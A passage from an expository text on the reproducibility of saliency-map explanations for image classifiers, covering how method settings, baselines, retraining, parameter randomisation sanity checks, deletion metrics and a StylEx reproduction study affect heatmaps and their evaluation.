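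With 50 superpixels, LIME could grey out about a million billion combinations. It samples a few hundred or a thousand, and the seed determines which ones. *Green LIME* (2025) calls the resulting instability the most frequent criticism of the method. In the worst examples in *SAM*, the SSIM was 0.18 between explanations from different seeds and 0.09 between explanations from 500 and 1,000 masked copies. The description of the seed experiment doesn't give the number of masked copies, which largely determines how much explanations from two seeds should differ.

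A later experiment suggests that LIME varies less between runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed, and compared how the runs ranked the ten most important superpixels. The agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as this correlation. The ranking result is compatible with the earlier one because the two measures cover different regions. The regions with the largest weights mostly keep their order, since those weights are large relative to the sampling error, while SSIM also counts the many regions whose weights are close to zero and change with every run.

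Meaningful perturbation, whose objective the CartoonX section explains, blurs whatever its mask deletes. A weak blur can leave an object recognisable, so the mask has to cover more of it. With a strong blur, blurring a few scattered spots may be enough to lower the score sharply. This would fit what Bansal and colleagues saw on ResNet-50, where the masks became noisier and sparser as the blur radius grew. On the robust version, they became smoother and more compact. Comparing the two classifiers at a single radius could miss this difference. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the SSIM between masks made with different radii was 0.27 for the ordinary classifier and 0.85 for the robust one.

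The number of iterations matters because the search doesn't always converge. In the studio couch example, ResNet-50's mask was stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default is 300 steps, so stopping ten steps earlier or later could change the mask. The robust network, by contrast, reached its final mask within about 10 steps.

The original method starts from a circular mask rather than a random one. Bansal and colleagues argue that the circle suits ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle, but may not suit other datasets. When they started from random masks instead, the random seed affected the result.

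### What happened to the accuracy scores

Two heatmaps can differ in every pixel and still be equally good. Bansal and colleagues therefore scored each heatmap by insertion, by deletion and by localisation error, which measures how badly the map locates the main object. These are the results for the ordinary ResNet-50. The number after the plus-minus sign is the average spread within one image when only the setting changes:

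| Setting changed | Insertion | Deletion | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 | 0.263 ± 0.114 |
| Occlusion, wide range | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 | 0.416 ± 0.283 |
| Occlusion, narrow range | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 | 0.465 ± 0.118 |
| LIME, seed | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 | 0.295 ± 0.157 |
| Meaningful perturbation, seed | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 | 0.265 ± 0.189 |

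Changing LIME's random seed moves the score of a single image by about 0.05, which was RISE's lead over Grad-CAM in insertion on ResNet-50. Localisation is the least stable of the three scores. The paper's text puts the spread caused by changing the patch width by one pixel at about 10% of the average localisation error, but its table shows a spread of about 0.1, which is roughly a quarter of the average. If the score counts each image as a hit or a miss, as localisation scores on ImageNet often do, a tiny shift in the heatmap can change a hit to a miss or a miss to a hit.

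These fluctuations mostly disappear in the averages that papers report. If seeds affect different images independently, the average over 1,735 images varies about 42 times less than the score of a single image, so LIME's average insertion score would vary by about 0.001. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) found that the average insertion and deletion scores of most of the methods it tested hardly changed across three seeds. A stable average is therefore not evidence that the heatmap of one patient's scan is stable.

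Other settings shift the scores of all images in the same direction, so they change the averages. For the average insertion score, changing the number of superpixels in LIME caused 130 times as much variation as changing the seed. In meaningful perturbation, the number of iterations caused 74 times as much variation as the seed, and the blur radius 17 times as much. These ratios are large partly because the seed has so little effect on an average. An author with little space can still use them to rank settings, and should report the number of superpixels before the seed.

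### Robust classifiers

Adversarial training penalises a classifier whose output changes sharply when the pixels change slightly. The gradient of a robust classifier therefore varies less between noisy copies of an image, and SmoothGrad gives nearly the same average however many copies it uses. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding noise to each image and comparing the plain gradients before and after. The Spearman correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust classifiers. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, it must have averaged less than 0.03 for the ordinary classifiers, which means that almost nothing of their original pixel ranking remained after the noise was added.

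Robust classifiers have a smaller advantage, or none, when the explanation method covers whole regions of the image. When the patch width varied over the wide range, the ordinary ResNet-50 had steadier occlusion maps than the robust one. For LIME, the robust classifiers did better on SSIM but not consistently on all three measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects against small changes to many pixels but not against the removal of a patch.

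The steadier heatmaps are a property of the robust classifiers and do not explain the decisions of any other classifier. If a hospital runs an ordinary network, knowing that a less accurate robust network would have had a more stable explanation does not help it explain its own network's decisions.

Bansal and colleagues also warn that smoothing heatmaps can make different classifiers look more alike. In one example, the SSIM between ResNet-50's heatmap and the robust network's plain gradient rose from 0.52 to 0.74 as SmoothGrad used more noisy copies of the image. Part of this rise is expected, because the robust network's gradient is already smooth and removing noise from one image usually brings it closer to any smooth image of the same scene. Both networks also classified every test image correctly, so they may have used some of the same evidence. But a reader who sees only the smoothed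 maps can't tell how much of the similarity comes from shared evidence and how much from smoothing.

### The baseline image of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients has a setting that no user can avoid. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$ and gives pixel $i$ the value

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits a pixel's attribution into two factors, the distance between the pixel and the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the path. If the distance is zero, the attribution is zero, however strongly the classifier responds to the pixel.

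Take an image of two pixels, the first black (0) and the second white (1), and a classifier whose score rises when the first pixel gets darker and when the second gets brighter:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.6\,(1-x_1)+0.3\,x_2$$

The score of the image is 0.9. The gradients are −0.6 and 0.3 everywhere, so each attribution is the distance from the baseline times the gradient:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Black pixel | White pixel | Sum |
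|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mid-grey | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

All three rows are correct, and in each the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, as the method guarantees. With a black baseline, the heatmap explains why the image scores higher than a black picture, so the black pixel can't be part of the reason. If the first pixel belonged to a dog's nose, a reader who didn't know the baseline would conclude that the classifier ignores noses.

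A "zero baseline" can be black or grey. Software usually subtracts the dataset's average colour before an image enters the network, so a zero inserted after that step is grey. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that zero is the default in many implementations and calls it "often pathological" because black pixels are themselves features.

*SAM* only partly reports this setting. It describes the baseline as a zero image in the main text, but in the supplement it averages over up to 100 trials with separate baselines and doesn't specify them. These baselines can't all have been the same image, because the heatmap changed between 10 and 100 trials, and repeating an identical calculation wouldn't change it.

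Later papers disagree about how much the baseline matters for average scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared its own method with two older ones on 500 ImageNet images, using a score called DiffID on which higher is better:

| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
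| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero-image baseline with a blurred copy of the input almost doubled the score of Integrated Gradients. The ranking also changed. The guided version came first with the average colour and last with the blurred copy, so testing only one baseline could have led to a different conclusion about which method was best.

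*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found a smaller effect when it tested twelve baselines on a modified form of Integrated Gradients. For the image model EVA-02, five single-colour baselines gave deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538, while one that shuffled parts of the image gave 0.659. The modification may have reduced the effect, and average scores can stay level while individual heatmaps change, as happens with LIME. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) states that black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent explanations.

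### Settings that change the question

Bansal and colleagues argue that high sensitivity to settings casts doubt on an explanation's correctness, and they propose measuring sensitivity when evaluating a method. Their argument holds for settings that control only precision, such as the number of copies in SmoothGrad or the seed in LIME. In these cases the method approximates a definite target, and a heatmap that changes with the seed hasn't reached it. Researchers can fix this by increasing the number of copies until the heatmap stops changing, and reporting that number with the remaining spread. A second team can then reproduce the result without the original seed.

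Changing the patch width, noise level or baseline changes what a saliency map measures. A small patch tests whether the classifier depends on a detail, while a large one tests whether it depends on a whole part, so neither map approximates the other. Researchers sometimes choose a setting to answer a specific question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a classifier of tissue slides by taking the baseline for a slide with a tumour from slides without one, so that the heatmap shows what distinguishes the two. A black baseline would give a different map, but the difference wouldn't be evidence that either map was wrong.

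Stability also doesn't show that a method is correct. A method that drew the same circle in the middle of every image would have an SSIM of 1 under any change of settings. The experiments can show that authors have to report these settings, but not which value gives the right heatmap.

The same problem affects methods that trace a prediction back to individual training examples. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that most of these methods are sensitive to certain key settings.

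### Retraining the classifier

So far the classifier has stayed the same. If a second team has to train its own, this adds another source of variation, because training starts from random weights and the images are presented in random order. Two equally accurate networks can still rely on different features.

In a short paper on chest X-rays, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, trained the same architecture twice and found considerable differences between the heatmaps of the two networks for every method they tried. They described Grad-CAM as largely unaffected by the choice of architecture. A fuller study by the same group, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two sets of X-rays.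 The group called the similarity between two training runs of one architecture repeatability, and the similarity between two architectures reproducibility. These are the SSIM values of the best and worst methods:

| Comparison | Collapsed lung: best | Collapsed lung: worst | Pneumonia: best | Pneumonia: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained twice | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.836 (XRAI) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
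| Different architectures | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.169 (plain gradient) | 0.754 (XRAI) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

XRAI sums Integrated Gradients over regions of the image. Grad-CAM scored above the group's minimum of 0.5 on the pneumonia images but below it on the collapsed-lung images, so the short paper's favourable assessment didn't hold for the second dataset.

The group also compared the heatmaps with the outputs of networks trained to outline the abnormality directly. Two such networks agreed with an SSIM of 0.976 on the collapsed lungs. That is a demanding standard for the heatmaps, because those networks learned from the same outlines, while a classifier is trained without any information about where the abnormality is. XRAI, the steadiest method, also changed too little when the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, so some of its steadiness may come from how it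 divides the image.

Each of these comparisons rests on one pair of networks. In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks per architecture and made a heatmap of the same image with each. They divided the size of the average heatmap $\mu$ by the size of the pixel-by-pixel standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

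Below 1, the differences between networks are larger than what they have in common. These are some of the results on Imagenette:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Plain gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 3.171 |

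The 30 ResNet-18 networks had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so differences in quality don't explain the variation. The order of the images also contributes, because the ratio for the plain gradient rose only from 0.69 to 0.83 when all networks started from the same weights.

Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it looks. For the 128 by 128 pixel images used, its heatmap from the last layer of a ResNet has only 4 by 4 cells, so heatmaps from different networks have little detail in which to differ. Grad-CAM also normally sets negative values to zero, and the ratio tends to be higher for maps without negative values. If every cell were a random number between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5, the standard deviation 0.29 and the ratio 1.7, even though the networks' maps had nothing in common. Random numbers between −1 and 1 would give a ratio near 0.

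Whether this variation is an error depends on what the heatmap is for. A doctor who asks why a particular network flagged a scan needs that network's heatmap, even if another network would have used other features. Woerl and colleagues are concerned with researchers who train a classifier to learn which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. A single network can mislead these researchers, and averaging the heatmaps of 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. The average describes the data better than any one network does, but it doesn't explain any particular deployed network.

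Research from 2025 supports the distinction between the two sources of variation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used data from online courses and varied the seeds of the model and the explanation method separately. Retraining the model changed feature importance far more than rerunning the explanation did. For images, conclusions drawn from many heatmaps have been more stable than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the importance of image regions to differently trained models, and its correlations were stable across training seeds. *CASE* tested whether heatmaps for different classes really differ, and each method's result was the same across five retrained copies of one network. Some methods failed the test when the heatmaps came from another layer of that network.

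## The parameter randomisation test: hidden settings in the evaluation

Bansal and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed the settings of the explanation method. Two years earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had instead kept the method fixed and randomised the classifier's learned parameters. If a heatmap stays the same after that, it can't explain what the classifier learned. Many researchers now use this parameter randomisation test to accept or reject explanation methods. But the test has its own settings, and two teams that choose them differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

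### Randomising a classifier layer by layer

The test has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap of an image with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
3. Make a new heatmap of the same image for the same class, and measure how similar it is to the first.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and compare again, until no trained weights remain.

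A method does well if the similarity falls quickly. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity in four ways: Spearman correlation with and without the signs of the values, SSIM, and a comparison of edge directions.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided back-propagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided back-propagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM one, failed because their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were random. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, guided back-propagation produced almost identical heatmaps with trained weights and with entirely random ones, and either heatmap could have passed for an explanation of the age estimate.

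Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier. They use a very simple network with one convolutional layer to show why edges appear. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the neighbouring ReLU units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient, even if the weights are random. People who see a bird's outline in the heatmap may assume that the network recognised the bird.

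A second test randomises the data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of these labels. The networks had learned nothing general about digits, but guided back-propagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its class.

### Signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. The bird in the test photograph stayed visible in the saliency maps after several blocks were randomised, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

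Two pixels are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the trained classifier's heatmap gives them 0.6 and −0.2, and randomising the weights flips both signs:

| Values compared | Trained | Randomised | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.6, −0.2 | −0.6, 0.2 | −1 |
| Absolute | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 1 |

The first pixel used to be evidence for the class and is now evidence against it, so the signed comparison shows a complete change, while the absolute comparison shows none. In a real network, random weights flip only about half of the signs, so the signed correlation ends near 0 instead of −1.

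The dispute over signs began before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that networks with random weights produce heatmaps similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to develop. They attributed the similarity to the missing signs and the black pixels.

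With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If two heatmaps share that many zeros and have unrelated positive values everywhere else, their Spearman correlation is about 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly therefore excluded the black pixels, and the correlation between absolute values on 50 digits dropped to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers and comparing the products. The remaining similarity came from the image, which is a factor in both heatmaps.

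Adebayo and colleagues wrote that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed these concerns, and the paper does report the correlation both with and without signs. The two sides now mostly agree on the numbers. Integrated Gradients depends on the trained weights, but a user who sees only absolute values may not notice this. A paper that says the method "passed" or "failed" has to state whether it tested signed or absolute values.

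### Scaling and the similarity measure

Before comparing two heatmaps, researchers have to bring them to a common scale. Adebayo and colleagues scaled theirs to the range from −1 to 1, which lets a single extreme pixel affect the result. SSIM includes this factor, computed for small patches of the two maps $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant, usually 0.0036 for this range. Take two unrelated patches with a standard deviation of 0.1 each. Their covariance is zero, and the factor is 0.15. Now suppose each map also has one pixel, outside the patch, that is ten times as large as the previous maximum. Scaling shrinks everything else tenfold, the standard deviations become 0.01, and the factor rises to 0.95. The patches are still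 unrelated, but they now score as nearly identical. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) instead divides each map by the square root of its average squared value, which one extreme pixel affects far less.

Noise also scores well under this formula. An "explanation" made of fresh random numbers has no covariance with the previous one, so it gets a nearly perfect result without using the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues had compared gradient heatmaps with random ones to calibrate their measures, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero. This confirmed that a high similarity is meaningful, but it also implies that pure noise would pass the test. Binder and colleagues argue that noise accounts for part of the plain gradient's good result, since gradients in deep ReLU networks vary erratically.

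Smooth heatmaps have the opposite problem. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM, guided back-propagation and Guided Grad-CAM all have similarly high similarity scores. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and the other two as failing, but a team that used only SSIM could easily have failed all three.

### Which end to start from

Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful heatmap should then stay partly the same. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake dark whether the later layers' weights are trained or random.

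Strong signals also tend to remain strong. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for a layer with random weights that receives two groups of signals. If the groups are equally large and one is at least ten times as strong, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger group to a unit to which the stronger group contributes positively. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the team randomised individual layers of a ResNet-34, the logits often stayed clearly correlated with the originals. The classifier had changed less than the test assumes, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been misleading.

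*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared randomising layers starting from the output and starting from the input, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance after the first layer was randomised. The heatmaps changed faster when randomisation started at the input, including those of guided back-propagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the other order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

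Both orders end with the same fully random network, so the order matters only for comparisons made while the network is partly random. The order doesn't explain the X-ray example, in which all the weights were random.

### Which images to use

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit too. Similar heatmaps from the trained and random networks could therefore both be correct.

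Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which training should change which part of the image the network relies on. In one, they paired small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The heatmaps from a random network marked both photographs. After training, guided back-propagation and the plain gradient both marked only the espresso. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

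Their evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps and doesn't overturn the original result for ordinary photographs. But it does show that guided back-propagation can respond to what a network has learned, so "independent of the model" is too strong. Someone who uses the method on single-object images still can't tell from the heatmap whether the network learned anything.

### Ranking methods or ruling them out

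The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check and object only to using it to rank methods that pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defends the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet, and notes that some methods don't. Adebayo and colleagues called their paper a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism made since 2021.

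Binder and colleagues support their objection with a second kind of test. They replaced the 30 most important regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided back-propagation did much better in this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both under randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, also did much better than those two methods. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in this result.

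The blurring test may also favour heatmaps that follow edges. Blurring a smooth area changes almost nothing, while blurring an edge removes detail that most classifiers use. A map of edges could therefore score well even if it were made without using the classifier. The published comparison doesn't include an edge detector, which would have shown whether this happens.

### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues, who include two members of Binder's team, proposed two replacements. One of them, Smooth MPRT, adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 heatmaps before randomisation and the 50 after, and compares the two averages. Noise in the heatmaps mostly cancels out, so it can no longer be mistaken for sensitivity to the weights. As expected, the apparent sensitivity of gradient methods fell the most, while that of guided back-propagation hardly changed. The largest gap in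 SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The gap should have shrunk more if noise had caused most of it.

Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and the layer order altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the heatmap has become:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

In this formula $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the heatmap from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the histogram of a heatmap's pixel values. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values spread evenly over the range. For a histogram with two bins, if 90% of the pixels fall into one bin before randomisation and 50% afterwards, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1.

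A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved the bright area from the dog to the sky without changing its values, the score would still be zero. The number of bins is also a new setting, which Hedström and colleagues fixed at 100 after trying different values.

Efficient MPRT ranked guided back-propagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known results of the original test. No method came first on all the datasets and networks. Random heatmaps ranked lower than they had under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

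Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results should stay stable under slight disturbances of the image or the network and change under severe ones. In each of 16 comparisons, one of the two revised tests scored higher than the original. The largest gain was from 0.600 to 0.740, on MNIST. On ImageNet, all eight gains were smaller than one standard deviation, and neither revised test scored higher than the original every time. The revisions are probably an improvement, but a small one for ordinary photographs.

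Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested produced at least somewhat different explanations after parameter randomisation, and they count this as passing the yes-or-no check. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided back-propagation failed the test because its explanations changed so little. Even the simplest use of the test therefore needs a threshold for how much change is enough.

Later papers have often kept the original settings. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) randomised a ResNet-18 from the top down and reported rank correlation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the same order and reported absolute correlations. It found more similarity when using Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, than when using rank correlation.

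### Scores based on removing pixels

Deletion scores leave the classifier intact, but they require choosing a value to replace the pixels and an order for removing them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues varied both on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector, using one network with 86% accuracy.

The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when the most important pixels were removed first and filled with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when the fill colours were random. The least important pixels were also removed first in a separate test, where a good heatmap should keep the probability high for as long as possible. In that test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, scored best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

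The edge detector did well because it gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with an average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input also produce negative values, and the procedure removed the most negative pixels first. These can matter a great deal to the network, unlike pixels with values near zero. If a paper describes the order only as "from least to most important", readers can't tell whether the most negative pixels or those nearest zero were removed first.

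The rankings also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. These are the values after removing the 100 most important pixels, about a tenth of each image:

| Replacement | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
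| Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Much of the agreement came from ranking the edge detector low. The average over 10,000 images still had narrow confidence intervals. A method can therefore be reliably better on average even though the score is little help in deciding which heatmap to trust for the next image.

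The two removal orders also gave conflicting results for individual heatmaps. A high score is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when they are removed last, so the two scores would be negatively correlated if the results agreed. The correlation was positive for every method, and 0.77 for SHAP. The images probably explain some of this, because an image that the network stops recognising after any small change gets a high score in both orders.

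These results come from one network and a few methods, and Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalising from them. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues made a broader comparison. They applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, using 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. The dummies were random numbers, an edge detector, and a blob fixed at the centre of the image.

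They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of methods come in the same order in both rankings. A tau of 0.9 means that 95% of the pairs do, and a tau of 0 means that half do, as expected by chance. Two metrics for the complexity of a heatmap agreed almost perfectly, with a tau of 0.94 to 1, so reporting both adds little. Among the six faithfulness metrics, no pair agreed significantly on all the networks and datasets.

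Changing the replacement value between black, white and two kinds of random colour could push the tau for pixel flipping, another name for the deletion score, below 0.2. This means that fewer than 60% of the pairs kept their order. The tau for selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, stayed above 0.85. This is a practical reason to remove patches, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

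None of the six metrics consistently ranked all three dummy heatmaps at the bottom. The randomisation test ranked the random heatmaps well, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. Pixel flipping and selectivity also did so on ResNet-50, probably because removing scattered pixels or patches damages the whole image, while following a sensible heatmap removes one compact region first. Another faithfulness metric ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

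Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several replacement values. A benchmark could instead prescribe one value, along with the patch size and the order of removal, so that readers could compare scores across papers. In the 2026 breast MRI experiment by Poolpol and colleagues, scores still depended on such choices. Using the same settings in every paper would not remove the contradictions between measures that Shanklin and colleagues described.

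## StylEx: a user study repeated by a second team

Some papers test their explanations on people instead of using deletion scores or randomisation tests, which have hidden settings of their own. *Explaining in Style* (Lang and colleagues, 2021) did this for StylEx, a method that explains a classifier by generating altered versions of an image. Two teams later tried to reproduce StylEx and repeated its user study. ReScience C published both reports, each titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, in May 2022. Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues had 54 participants, and van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues had 30 for each part of the study.

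### Altered images instead of a heatmap

A heatmap can mark a cat's eyes as important, but it can't show whether the classifier's output depends on their colour, their shape or the size of the pupils. StylEx generates an image of the same cat with larger pupils and measures how much the probability of "cat" changes. This is called a counterfactual explanation because it shows what the output would have been if the input had been different.

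StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the image, and changing a single coordinate often changes a single visible feature. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier, so its images may leave out details that the classifier uses. When Lang and colleagues trained one this way on retinal scans, the generated images all fell into the class "healthy".

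They therefore included the classifier in the training. An encoder turns the input image into a vector, StylEx appends the classifier's output to it, and the generator rebuilds the image from the result. After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter to the classifier:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to class $y$.
2. Shift each style coordinate up and down in each image and record how the logit of $y$ changes.
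3. Pick the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images for which this one change raised the logit by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest.

According to the paper's text, the search ends when it has found $M$ attributes or has no images left. The pseudocode instead continues while there are fewer than $M$ attributes *or* some images are left, so it can end up averaging over no images. The "or" should be an "and". The error probably didn't delay anyone much, because Lang and colleagues released a notebook that runs the search.

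AttFind returns only a coordinate and a direction. A person has to look at the altered images and decide what the coordinate represents, such as "glasses" or "open mouth". StylEx therefore depends on human judgement at least as much as a heatmap does. An attribute that everyone recognises could still have little effect on the classifier's output.

### The training objective

Lang and colleagues give the loss as a plain sum:

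$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\mathcal{L}_{reg}+\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ rewards images that the discriminator takes for real. The regularisation term $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ comes from StyleGAN2 and keeps the image from changing much faster in some directions of the generator's input than in others. The classifier loss $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for the rebuilt image $x'$ and the original $x$. The reconstruction loss has three parts of its own:

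$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=\|x'-x\|_1+\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}+\|E(x')-E(x)\|_1$$

The first part compares the pixels of the two images. The second, LPIPS, compares the features that a separate trained network extracts from them, and the third compares the vectors that the encoder $E$ produces for them.

No coefficients appear in either formula. Van de Geijn and colleagues corresponded with Oran Lang and inspected the released model, and their report lists these settings for the original beside their own:

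| Setting | Original | van de Geijn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of pixel, LPIPS and encoder parts | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Weights of reconstruction, adversarial and classifier losses | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Weight of the regularisation term | unknown | 1 |
| Optimiser | unknown | Adam |
| Step size | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Image width in pixels | 256 | 32 |

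Two of the three reconstruction parts therefore count a tenth as much as the printed formula implies, so a team that followed the paper exactly would have trained a different model. If the pixel, LPIPS and encoder parts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for some image, their sum under the printed formula is 1.0, and the pixels account for 20% of it. With the actual weights, the sum is 0.28 and the pixels account for 71%. In this example, the classifier loss also counts about three and a half times as much relative to reconstruction as the printed formula implies.

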